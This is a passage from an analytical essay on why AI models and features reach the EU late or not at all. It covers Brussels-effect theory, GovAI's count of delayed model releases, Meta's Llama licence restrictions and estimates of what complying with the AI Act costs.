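Australia eventually changed its law so that platforms could no longer avoid paying by blocking news. On 20 August 2026 its parliament passed a levy on large platforms that do not make deals with publishers, according to Reuters' *Australia Passes Law To Levy Tech Giants* (2026). Reuters gives the rate as 2.5 per cent of advertising revenue, while IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* gives it as 2.75 per cent. A platform can owe the levy whether or not it carries news, according to PYMNTS. To escape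 it by leaving, Meta would therefore have to give up all or most of its Australian advertising business. A company that can no longer apply pressure by withholding can still ask its own government to do so. Before the law passed, Meta argued that the levy could violate Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and raised the possibility of American trade action.

The precedents suggest that an actual block has more effect than talk of leaving, but they are too few and too different to prove it. Altman was dealing with the EU, a far larger market than Australia, where Facebook removed a service that millions of people already used. Facebook's dispute was about payments, so it could settle without redesigning anything. Most withheld AI products are new, and making them comply may take substantial engineering work.

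### Telling pressure from caution

A cautious company and one seeking leverage over regulators may both delay a launch and blame the same law. They should behave differently in other ways, though none of these differences would prove a company's motive.

A company that wants its users to put pressure on regulators has to blame regulation publicly. If OpenAI wanted Europeans to blame regulation for the late arrival of dots, it would have had to tell them that regulation was the reason. A company that quietly leaves a country off a launch list is probably not campaigning, although it may still be complaining to officials in private. A public explanation doesn't prove that a company is campaigning, because customers will ask about a missing feature and the company has to tell them something. There is stronger evidence of a campaign if the company also asks customers to contact politicians, or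 uses the absence to argue against parts of the law unrelated to the product.

Timing can also help show whether a company is withholding a product to apply pressure. Facebook blocked news within a day of the bill passing the lower house and a week before the Senate passed it, according to the dates in Wikipedia's *News Media Bargaining Code*. The code did not yet apply to anyone, so Facebook could have waited if it had wanted only to avoid liability, but it would have lost the chance to change the bill. Apple's 2025 list of missing features, published a day before its response to the DMA review, looks like campaigning, though a formal review is also the proper occasion for such complaints.

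A company that mainly wants to launch should be willing to accept a workable compromise, such as a limited release while talks continue. Rejecting one makes more sense if the company is holding out for a change in the law. But it is hard to tell whether an offer was workable, as in the dispute over Siri AI, because officials may propose something that a company's engineers consider unsafe.

Engineering work is probably the best sign that a company is withholding a product out of caution, because building a compliant version wastes money if the company expects the rule to disappear. Apple reported such work on Live Translation while it was campaigning against the DMA. But outsiders rarely see this work until the product is released, and a company may pay for both engineers and lobbyists because it does not know which will succeed.

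Companies reply that naming a legal obstacle to a launch is not lobbying, because hiding the reason would mislead customers and investors. Altman's defenders can point out that his statement was conditional and that he promised to try to comply. The Decoder (2023) argued that he was "just stating the obvious", since any company must leave a market where it cannot obey the law, and that OpenAI never intended to leave Europe to Google. Officials also benefit from calling such a statement blackmail, because the word shifts the blame for a missing product from the law to the company.

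The reply is fair but incomplete, because a true statement can also be a form of pressure. That pressure may be justified. Hirschman recalls that Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century philosopher, welcomed the new ease of moving wealth abroad because it restrained arbitrary rulers. A company that publicises the flaws in a badly drafted rule may help everyone who has to follow it. Officials therefore gain little from trying to establish a company's motive. They would learn more by asking which change to the rule would be enough for the company to launch, and whether it would commit to a date if they made that change.

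## Two views of how far rules tied to a market can reach

When a company withholds a product from Europe, whether out of caution or to pressure regulators, people elsewhere usually go on using it. Researchers disagree about how much European rules help those people. Some expect a market as large as the EU to change what companies sell everywhere. Others point out that a rule attached to sales in a market binds only the companies that sell there, so customers elsewhere may get the product unchanged.

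### A large market changes what companies sell everywhere

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed case that EU rules on AI would spread. They wrote about the 2021 draft of the AI Act, before ChatGPT was released, and reworked Bradford's five conditions into two business decisions. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too or keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world.

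By the time it makes the second decision, the company has already paid the fixed costs of complying. Let *D* be the cost of keeping a second version, which includes duplicate engineering and working out which customer should get which product. Let *L* be the revenue the company would lose outside the EU because customers there like the compliant version less, and *K* the extra cost of supplying it to them. In simplified form, the company sells one version everywhere when

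*D* > *L* + *K*.

*L* can be negative because some customers take compliance as a sign of quality. Australians and New Zealanders, for example, tend to trust the CE mark that the EU requires on many products.

*D* depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". If a rule affects a model's training data, the company may have to train and maintain two models. If it affects only the interface, a second version costs very little. After a 2018 change in the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to reduce what its Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

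They therefore expected the rules to spread for some products but not others. Medical devices were a strong candidate, because manufacturers usually sell one device worldwide and would have to repeat expensive safety studies for a second. Software for hiring and managing workers was less certain. A global platform such as LinkedIn would find it costly to split its algorithms by region, but the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions anyway. They expected little spread in credit scoring, policing, or water and electricity supply, where governments or local companies run the systems and the products already vary by country. They also expected outright bans to spread rarely, since a company can leave the banned product out of its European range.

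They thought general-purpose models might spread EU standards, partly because customers building high-risk products on a model could require compliance in their contracts. But those customers might be able to comply by training the model further on a few examples or filtering its output themselves. Developers could also forbid high-risk uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, an early language model, already barred using it to decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

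Siegmann and Anderljung guessed that much of the DMA would have little effect outside Europe, because having a separate policy for Europe might cost gatekeepers little and the conduct the law forbids is profitable. Apple's decision to leave features out of European iPhones fits that guess. Anderljung later defended their overall forecast in a debate at SNV, a German think tank, against Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who expected the AI Act to have only a limited Brussels effect.

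### The California effect

The idea that strict rules spread from large markets is older than the EU's digital laws. In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel described a "California effect", in which product standards rise towards those of a large, strict market. His best-known example was California's limits on car emissions. According to *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022), Vogel described companies that had to meet strict rules in one place and then lobbied for similar rules in others. The paper says he did not claim that carmakers found it cheaper to build every car to the Californian standard, although people often retell the example that way.

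Bradford points out that companies lobby for matching rules at home to burden local competitors. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, add that a matching rule also lets a company make one product for both markets. In the 1980s the German government pushed for tighter emission limits across the European Community, with more confidence because German carmakers already met American standards for export. Perkins and Neumayer also found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves. Greenhill and colleagues found that workers' collective rights similarly depended on whom a country traded with, not how much it traded.

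In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, however, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. Even its neighbours did not appear to follow it. But total spending on reducing pollution is a much broader measure than car standards, so this result limits Vogel's idea more than it refutes it.

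Frankenreiter tested the common assumption that internet companies apply one market's rules everywhere to avoid the cost of maintaining separate versions. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Google and Facebook had announced changes for users everywhere. Many other American services also rewrote their policies, but most of those that did so to meet the GDPR limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans. Only a small minority complied with the GDPR worldwide, and Frankenreiter doubts that even they did so to save the cost of separate policies. He thinks they more likely wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy.

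Siegmann and Anderljung had cited a more encouraging figure: 58 per cent of popular websites offered Americans the GDPR's rights to erase their data and to take it elsewhere. The two findings are compatible, because offering two rights is much easier than following the whole law. Privacy policies also don't describe everything websites do. After the GDPR took effect, websites connected to fewer third-party services, even when both the website and its visitors were outside the EU.

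Recent writers on AI disagree about how much of the Brussels effect remains. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) takes for granted that companies standardise on the strictest rules they face. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Almada, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to be influential but perhaps less so than the GDPR, because it relies on institutions that other countries lack and on compromises specific to EU politics.

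Some critics worry about what would happen if the Act did spread. According to AI World, Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that the Act protects fundamental rights with the tools of product safety law, so countries that adopt its model could end up with weaker protection than the EU intended. Safety law works best on harms that engineers can measure, such as electric shock, and the loss of a fair hearing is harder to measure. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) raises a different objection, that a company's compliance does not make a rule legitimate in countries whose citizens had no part in writing it.

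### Rules tied to sale bind only those who sell

The argument that such rules leak is familiar from climate policy. When a country taxes carbon emissions, its steelmakers' costs rise, some customers switch to foreign steel, and foreign plants emit more. Economists call this carbon leakage. If the tax cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes and foreign plants emit 30 tonnes more, the leakage rate is 30 per cent and the net reduction is 70 tonnes. One remedy is to charge importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods, as the EU now does for steel and cement.

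An AI rule attached to sales already works like that import charge. A developer that sells in Europe can't escape it by moving its offices abroad. But the rule doesn't necessarily reduce harm outside Europe. Suppose that every developer has a fifth of its users in Europe, and that a safety rule halves the harm each product does per user. Total harm falls by half if developers apply the rule worldwide, but only by a tenth if they apply it just in Europe. A developer that stays out of Europe spares Europeans the product's harm but also denies them its benefits, and nothing changes for its other users.

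The companies that stay out may also be the ones that most need the rule. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly can comply with few changes, so it enters the market. A careless developer would have to change a lot, which gives it more reason to stay out. This worry is stronger the less business the careless developer has in Europe.

How much this matters to Europeans depends on where the harm occurs. A biased hiring tool harms people who apply to the employers that use it, so keeping the tool out of Europe mostly protects Europeans. But a model that helps criminals write malicious software can harm a European hospital even when they use it outside Europe, much as carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever a factory emits it.

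The analogy is also weaker because carbon leakage means that the tax causes emissions to rise abroad, whereas a developer that skips Europe would usually have sold the same product elsewhere anyway. Its absence leaves part of the risk uncovered by the rules, but doesn't move any risk abroad unless, for example, the developer uses the computing power it would have needed for Europeans to serve more people in other countries.

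European rules can also reach organisations that never sell to European consumers. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which looks at companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, finds that customers can pass the Act's requirements on to suppliers abroad through contracts and audits. But its examples also give the sceptics some support. The Act may cover a credit score that an African company produces for an EU lender, but may not cover a fraud detector used only inside an African bank. The rules are also harder to enforce abroad. AI World reports research by Czerniawski (2024), who found that the GDPR was persistently difficult to enforce outside the EU and expects similar trouble with the AI Act.

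### Which AI safety practices are divisible

Both sides can accept that indivisible practices spread to other markets and that divisible ones, which a company can cheaply change for one market, usually don't. They disagree about which AI safety practices are divisible.

| Practice | Can a company confine it to one market? | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data notices | Yes, by showing users different text | Whether customers elsewhere object to getting less |
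| Age checks | Yes, by location or account country | Whether other governments demand them too |
| Feature switches | Yes, usually with a software setting | Whether other parts of the product depend on the feature |
| Training data | Only with a separate or adapted model | Whether adjusting a finished model would satisfy the rule |
| Pre-release testing | Partly: the findings apply to every copy, but launch dates can differ | Whether the company waits for the results before launching elsewhere |
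| Security of model weights | Hardly, if one model serves every market | Whether the rule covers copies stored abroad |

The top half of the table is mostly uncontroversial. Frankenreiter's work on websites shows that companies readily use different data notices in different markets, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected chatbot labels to spread only if customers elsewhere came to value them. Age checks are probably even less likely to spread for commercial reasons. A company can turn them on country by country, and each additional country means paying for more checks and losing more users at sign-up.

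Training data is harder to classify. A rule that requires a less biased dataset may force a company to retrain its model, and the company would have good reason to sell the new model everywhere. A rule that requires European data for European users would have the opposite effect, because the company would need a separate model for them. Changing a model worldwide also doesn't necessarily protect people outside the regulated market. When X agreed to stop training Grok on Europeans' public posts, the promise affected a model that people use in many countries, but it gave Americans no control over their posts.

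Testing a model for one market can also benefit others, because a flaw in a shared model affects every market that uses it. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a company that discovers a fault through its European checks may feel compelled to fix it worldwide, especially if an American court could later ask why it ignored a known problem. They also suggest that companies may instead separate their products so that faults found in Europe don't count against them elsewhere. Withholding a model from Europe at first is a simpler way to separate the markets, because the company can launch in the United States before it finishes its European checks.

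Security is the strongest case for the view that one market's rules can spread to others. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so guarding the servers in Frankfurt achieves little if the same weights are unprotected in Texas. A rule that requires a developer to secure the model it sells in Europe therefore requires better security everywhere, as long as the developer sells that model in Europe.

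That condition matters because an indivisible rule also makes entry more expensive, so the practices most likely to spread once a company enters a market can also be the most likely to keep it out. On top of ordinary compliance costs, the company has to pay for a second version (*D*) or bear the cost of selling the compliant one worldwide (*L* + *K*), whichever is cheaper. Suppose Europe is worth €60 million a year to a developer, direct compliance costs €10 million and a second model would cost €100 million. If selling the compliant model everywhere costs €40 million, the developer can enter and still make €10 million, less any expected fines, and customers everywhere get the safer model. If it costs €70 million, the developer stays out and nobody gets the safer model.

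Market share gives a rough idea of where that limit lies. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of world spending on AI at between 5 and 20 per cent. If a company's profits follow the same pattern, the EU is worth between about 5 and 25 per cent of what it earns elsewhere. A company that can't make a separate version for the EU would leave rather than accept a worldwide change that costs more than its EU profits. Most testing and security probably costs a large developer far less than that, but a rule that made its models much less useful could cost more.

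### What each view predicts when a product returns

A delay is compatible with both views. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to develop a product for other markets first and pay for European compliance later. The two views differ on what happens after the delay.

If rules spread, a company will probably use the delay to build a compliant product, then also sell it in other markets where a second version would be expensive. Its next product will probably comply from the start and reach Europe sooner. By Vogel's reasoning, the company may lobby for a similar rule at home once it complies, though it has reason to oppose one while it is still withholding its product from Europe.

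If companies can avoid a market's rules elsewhere, the company will probably return to Europe with notices, age checks and disabled features that apply only to Europeans. Customers elsewhere will probably notice no change. The next product may well reach Europe late again, because the company will have learned to make European versions rather than change how it builds its products.

A product that returns unchanged is weak evidence for either view, because it may have complied all along or the regulator may have relented. Notices shown only in Europe don't settle much either, since they would appear under either view. The lower half of the table offers a better test. If a company retrained a model to satisfy a European rule and kept selling the old one elsewhere, that would count heavily against the idea that such practices spread. Selling the retrained model everywhere would count in its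 favour, provided the company had not already planned the change. Models change so quickly that a product arriving in Europe half a year late will often differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the law.

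## How often AI models are withheld from Europe, and which laws are responsible

Disputes over withheld AI products usually focus on a few famous launches, which cannot show how common the practice is. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, published a broader comparison. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's availability in the United States, the EU and the UK.

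The researchers looked for models released in the United States that reached the EU or the UK later or not at all. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence. They call these judgements tentative, and they name only the primary cause in each case, so other causes may also have contributed.

### One release in nine

Roughly nine in ten models reached the EU with no delay.

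| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the day | One, of 71 days, to the web app only | None |

The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases, which seems to be the sum of the EU and UK figures. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 for the EU, and 7 per cent is about 26 for the UK. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would therefore be counted twice. The number of different models would be about 41 if every model affected in the UK was also affected in the EU, and higher if some were affected only in the UK.

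The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 absences (82 per cent) mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, including scarce computing power, limited language support and unfinished products, and the remaining three fall in neither group. Regulation was the main reason a model arrived late or not at all in about one in thirteen of the 750 possible cases (375 releases in two markets).

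For many users, access to the best model matters more than access to the average one, so the researchers checked which model ranked highest at each point in time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. People in the UK never had to wait for the leading model. People in the EU waited once in eight years, for ten weeks in the spring of 2024, when Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus was unavailable there. The delay affected only those who relied on that app. This weakens the argument that European companies lose to competitors because they have to work with older models.

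Meta's policy clearly explains a good part of the overall figure. If Meta made 75 of the 375 releases, for example, its 26 per cent rate would account for about 20 of the 41 EU absences, and the rate for the other three companies would be about 7 per cent. The true split may be different.

Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI's researchers suggest two reasons. First, the companies had grown from research groups into businesses, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. Second, regulators had made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models. For example, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published a report on privacy risks in language models in April 2025. The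 law firm King & Spalding (2025) describes it as practical guidance for organisations that use such models.

Five months without a delay could also be luck. Over the eight years, the four companies released an average of about four models a month, or about twenty in five months. If each model had an independent 11 per cent chance of being late in the EU, all twenty would arrive on time about one time in ten. The companies probably released models faster than that in 2026, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But the record covers only publicly available models, and in the same months developers offered several others only to organisations they had approved.

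### Why data protection law comes first

According to the researchers, data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text-only models. One likely reason is that a face or voice can identify a person without a name, and developers cannot easily remove it without spoiling the data. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions when a company uses biometric data to identify someone.

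The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, a month before the first release in the dataset, so the data include no earlier period for comparison. The UK is the closest thing to a control group, since it has similar data protection law but had about fifteen fewer absences. GovAI's researchers think the difference arose because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to training and using language models. If they are right, the EU could remove some of the delays by giving companies clearer and faster answers, without changing the GDPR's text.

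Language could also explain part of the gap, because a model that works well only in English is ready for Britain before Poland. It can't explain all of it, because even if all nine absences with non-regulatory causes were in the EU, they would account for only nine of the roughly fifteen extra cases there.

The researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had delayed a model. This is a weak test of the AI Act, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the eight years, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends. A company could have released a model in Europe in early 2026 without meeting those duties and faced no fine. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later, Figueiredo reported.

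The GovAI figures are an even weaker test of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), because a company can release a model in Europe on time and still leave a feature such as Siri AI off European phones. They therefore do not contradict Apple's complaint about the DMA, but they do suggest that when EU regulation delays a model, the law responsible is usually the GDPR.

John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, asked policymakers to consider delays in access as one factor when they design and apply rules for AI, but did not call for the law's repeal (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

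### Claude 3 Opus arrived on time for developers

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, developers in the EU could use it immediately through an application programming interface (API), which let them build the model into their own software. The API was available in 159 countries, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Anthropic also offered Opus on its website, but when journalists at TNW, a European technology site, tried to use it there, they saw a message that it was not yet accessible in their region. They gained access on 14 May, 71 days after the launch and within a day of OpenAI's release of a rival model, GPT-4o. Opus then cost Europeans €18 a month plus tax, according to TNW's *Europe, meet Claude* (2024).

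Data protection law may explain why Anthropic launched its API in Europe before its app. A business that builds a product on an API usually decides why and how to use its customers' data, so the GDPR calls it the controller and gives it the main duties towards those customers. Anthropic, as the processor, handles the data on the business's instructions and has fewer duties. For its own app, Anthropic is the controller. When the app opened in Europe, Anthropic named an Irish subsidiary as controller for users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland and changed its data retention period to 30 days, according to The Decoder. Having to make these arrangements would have given Anthropic a reason to launch the app later than the API.

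However, the evidence is only circumstantial. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributed the app's absence to stricter data protection rules, but cited unnamed media reports. Canada makes this explanation less certain. Anthropic announced Claude's arrival there with an iPhone app and a plan for teams, both of which had launched on 1 May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches AI Assistant Claude in Europe*, so Canadians were still waiting for Claude at the beginning of May. They had to wait for the API as well as the app. The GDPR did not cover them, though Canada has its own privacy law. Anthropic seems to have been launching Claude country by country, and the order may account for some of the 71 days.

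The delay also affected Europeans less than its length suggests, because the API was available. A programmer in Lisbon could use Opus the day it came out, and anyone in Portugal could use an app the programmer built on it. Only people who wanted Anthropic's own chatbot and did not write software had to wait.

### Meta's licences kept the models from European developers

Meta did roughly the reverse with its Llama models, shutting out European developers but not the people who used products from those developers' competitors. In July 2024, it told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama in the coming months, but not in the EU, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would also withhold later multimodal models. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta still planned to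 release the model in the UK.

Meta carried this out in the licence for Llama 3.2 that September. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded at the release that Hugging Face, a site from which many developers download models, also told visitors that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. The next version, Llama 3.3, had the same exclusion, but it had no effect because the model handled only text. The Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were multimodal, so the clause applied to them. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported that EU companies and residents could not use them at all. Even European developers who wanted only to process text lost access, because Meta had not released a text-only version.

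Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains the exclusion's odd boundaries. A company with its principal place of business outside the EU may use the models, and its developers in an EU office may work on them. It may also sell the resulting product to Europeans, but its European subsidiaries may not take part. An engineer in Paris could therefore work with Llama 4 for an American employer but could not use it at home for a personal project. An American company could also build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in France, where a French competitor could not build on the model at all.

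The licence therefore didn't keep Llama's images, text or mistakes away from Europeans. It put European software companies at a disadvantage, as critics of EU rules argue, but did little to protect people whose personal data Meta had used in training, because restricting who could download the model didn't remove their photographs from the training data.

Meta's motive is also hard to determine because the company did not name a law in its statement. Silicon Republic, citing Axios, reported that the concern was how to train models on data from the EU, which points to the GDPR. But a rule about training on Europeans' data does not by itself stop a company from offering Europeans a model trained on other people's data. Meta may have feared that regulators would object to the finished model anyway, thought the model would be a poor product without European data, or wanted to put pressure on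 regulators. All three motives could fairly be described as "regulation", but offering the model would have carried a legal risk only in the first case.

### How far to trust the count

Companies decide in private whether to delay a model, so the study as a whole depends largely on their own statements and news reports based on them. Companies that want softer rules have a reason to blame the law, and few like to admit that a product was not ready or that they were short of computing power. Both tendencies would make regulation look more important than it was. GovAI notes that the study has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

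Still, regulation would remain the primary cause of most of the 68 absences even if the researchers were wrong about 21 of the 56 they attributed to it. That many separate errors seem unlikely. A shared error is more plausible, because several absences may rest on the same statement. For example, if Meta's explanation for its multimodal models was misleading, the researchers would be wrong about every absence they explained with it. The finding that data protection was the main legal barrier is less secure than the finding that regulation was the main cause, because companies often complain about European rules in general rather than about a specific law.

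Counting every release equally also gives a small experimental model the same weight as one that millions of people use, and a ten-week wait the same weight as a permanent exclusion. The 11 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Europeans lost. A better measure would multiply the length of each delay by the number of people who would have used the model and by how much better it was than what they already had. By that measure, a delay to Claude 3 Opus could outweigh a dozen delays to minor models, although nobody has published such a calculation.

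A count of models also tends to miss delays to products and features. GPT-4o reached Europeans in May 2024, but people in the EU did not get ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on that model, until October. A count based on the model's release date would show no delay. OpenAI launched Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, in December 2024. Fortune noted in January 2025 that it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, and OpenAI released it there at the end of February. A list of language models might omit Sora because it is not a large language model in the usual sense.

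The researchers found that companies faced greater barriers with voice and video. The share of late releases might have been higher if they had counted features and video generators as well as language models. But Fortune's article shows why a systematic count is useful. It attributed the delays to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Apple's AI features and Sora to Europe's laws, without separating one law from another or considering other causes.

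The study's four companies also cannot represent the whole industry. It leaves out Microsoft, Apple, xAI and every Chinese developer. The dataset therefore omits DeepSeek, which Italy's data protection authority ordered in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data. That order is one of the clearest cases of the GDPR keeping a chatbot from Europeans. Including small developers could raise or lower the rate, since some may skip Europe because they cannot afford lawyers, as Draghi feared, while others may launch there without legal advice.

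A comparison with the United States also cannot detect a rule that delays launches in every market. If a company finishes a model in March but holds it back until June to complete checks for the EU, then launches everywhere on the same day, Europeans and Americans both wait three months, but the count shows no delay. The fall in European delays since 2024 may therefore mean that companies have learned to comply faster, or that they have begun to prepare for European rules before launching anywhere. The second would be a form of the Brussels effect, but release dates alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

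### After the count ends

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. When enforcement of its rules for these models began in August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Some of the published summaries lacked basic information. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, but not which version, so readers could not work out which pages were in it.

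Some developers may have responded to the new duty by staying in Europe and publishing an inadequate summary or none. A company can do this as long as it expects the Commission to tolerate it, and a count like GovAI's will record its models as released on time. If the Commission starts to impose fines, the company will have to write a proper summary, take the risk or withdraw the model. Release dates will begin to reflect the burden of the AI Act only after that happens.

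Lawmakers may also change which law is the biggest obstacle to releasing AI models in Europe. The proposed amendments to the GDPR are meant to make it easier to use personal data in AI development, but the EU is also reviewing its copyright rules, including those in the AI Act, to protect authors. Markeviciute warns that applying copyright too rigidly could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe. Copyright covers much of the text, music and film that developers use for training, including works that contain no personal data, so a developer could satisfy every data protection authority in Europe and still have a reason to launch late.

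## What a delay reveals about the cost of compliance

GovAI's researchers attributed most late or missing AI models to regulation, but their count does not measure what compliance would have cost. Estimating that cost from a delay requires knowing what the company gains and loses by waiting.

### The choice between launching and waiting

A company can usually delay a launch, but the earlier test for entering a market, *V* > *C* + *pF*, only compares launching now with never launching. Let *v* be the monthly profit a product would earn in the market, *C* the one-off cost of complying, *F* the fine for a breach and *p* the chance of having to pay it. Waiting *m* months costs the company *mv* in lost profit. If regulators clarify the law in the meantime, *p* falls by *d*.

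Suppose a company can sell a product in Europe for the next 24 months. Complying costs €60 million, and the fine would be €1 billion. If the company launches now, it has a 10 per cent chance of paying the fine. If it waits six months for guidance, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

| Monthly profit | Choice | Profit before costs | Compliance | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10m | Launch now | €240m | €60m | €100m | €80m |
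| €10m | Wait six months | €180m | €60m | €10m | €110m |
| €20m | Launch now | €480m | €60m | €100m | €320m |
| €20m | Wait six months | €360m | €60m | €10m | €290m |

The company waits if the product would earn €10 million a month and launches at once if it would earn €20 million. In general, it waits when

*dF* > *mv*.

Waiting lowers the expected fine by €90 million in this example, so the company waits whenever the product would earn less than €15 million a month. *C* doesn't affect this decision because the company pays it either way. It would make the same two choices whether compliance cost €20 million or €100 million. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company is worried about fines, but it provides little evidence about the size of *C*.

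When the company releases the product, outsiders can at least infer that the cost of compliance, *C*, was less than the company still expected to earn from it. In the €10 million case, that upper limit is €170 million, nearly three times the true cost.

*C* matters more when a product has a short commercial life, as many AI models do. Suppose the €10 million product will be obsolete after 12 months. The company would lose €40 million by launching now and €10 million by waiting, so it doesn't launch. If compliance cost €40 million instead, the company would launch after six months and make a profit of €10 million. We can therefore sometimes learn more about *C* from a product that never arrives than from one that arrives late, but only relative to what the product would have earned.

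The cost of compliance can also affect the choice to wait if the company might learn that it can't sell the product at all. If there is a 10 per cent chance of that, waiting saves the company an average of €6 million, which is 10 per cent of the €60 million it would otherwise waste on compliance. That is small beside the €90 million reduction in the expected fine. Engineering is a bigger exception, because if a compliant version takes six months to build, the company has no lawful product to launch today and the delay reflects the time the work takes.

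### Adding the value of a softer rule

A company may also hope that its absence will persuade officials to relax the rule. As before, let *S* be what a softer rule would save the company on this product and later ones, and *q* the amount by which withholding this one raises the chance of getting it. The company now waits when

*dF* + *qS* > *mv*.

For the product that earns €20 million a month, a six-month delay costs €120 million in lost profit and lowers the expected fine by only €90 million. That is a net loss of €30 million, so the lower fine alone would not justify waiting. But if a softer rule would save the company €500 million, the company will wait provided that the delay raises the chance of that rule by more than 6 percentage points.

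An outsider who knew that the product would have earned €20 million a month could conclude only that the company's reasons for waiting six months were worth more than €120 million in total. The company may have feared a fine, hoped for a softer rule, or both. If it was also short of computing power, it could have used the capacity it saved to serve customers elsewhere, which would add to the value of waiting. The length of the delay does not set a minimum value for any one of these reasons.

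Even that minimum may be close to zero, because a new assistant may earn little in its first months, or lose money if the company offers it free to attract users. Waiting then costs the company almost nothing, so a slight worry about the law is enough to justify a delay. A long delay to an unprofitable feature can therefore be weaker evidence of a regulatory burden than a short delay to a profitable one.

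By the same reasoning, a company that launched at once when it could have waited for guidance must have thought that waiting was worth less than the profit it would lose. X and LinkedIn kept their AI products in Europe while Meta held back, but their compliance costs need not have been lower than Meta's. They may have expected a smaller fine, had more to lose by leaving, or seen less chance of changing the law.

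### What complying with the AI Act costs

Delays reveal so little about *C* that it is better to estimate it directly. Several organisations have tried this for the AI Act, and the best-known figure is almost certainly too high. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Commission's draft would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, and added in a press release that a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

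Mueller took the underlying numbers from research that the Brussels think tank CEPS had done for the Commission with two partners. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied a 17 per cent compliance cost to all investment in AI. CEPS had meant that figure only for high-risk systems, which it assumed were 10 per cent of the total, and only for companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Limiting the cost to high-risk systems would by itself reduce his €31 billion to about €3 billion.

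The €400,000 figure also comes from an unfavourable case. CEPS had estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system (the procedures and records it uses to check its own work) and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Mueller seems to have added a year's maintenance to the top of the range. A company that already has such a system would pay much less, and its second product would cost less than its first.

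Mueller defended his total by saying that it included these quality systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff replied that they had left them out because most companies making AI systems already had them. Mueller also said that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk". That seems right, but it weakens his own figure, because the Commission expected a fraction of 5 to 15 per cent. By his method, that would put the five-year cost between about €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

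Both sides had a stake in the dispute. CEPS was defending its own work for the Commission. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson call the Center for Data Innovation a "high-profile US lobbyist" and also criticise the Commission's analysis. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission put the added cost at 6 to 10 per cent of investment in high-risk systems, including the cost of verifying compliance, and they warn that the true cost could be higher.

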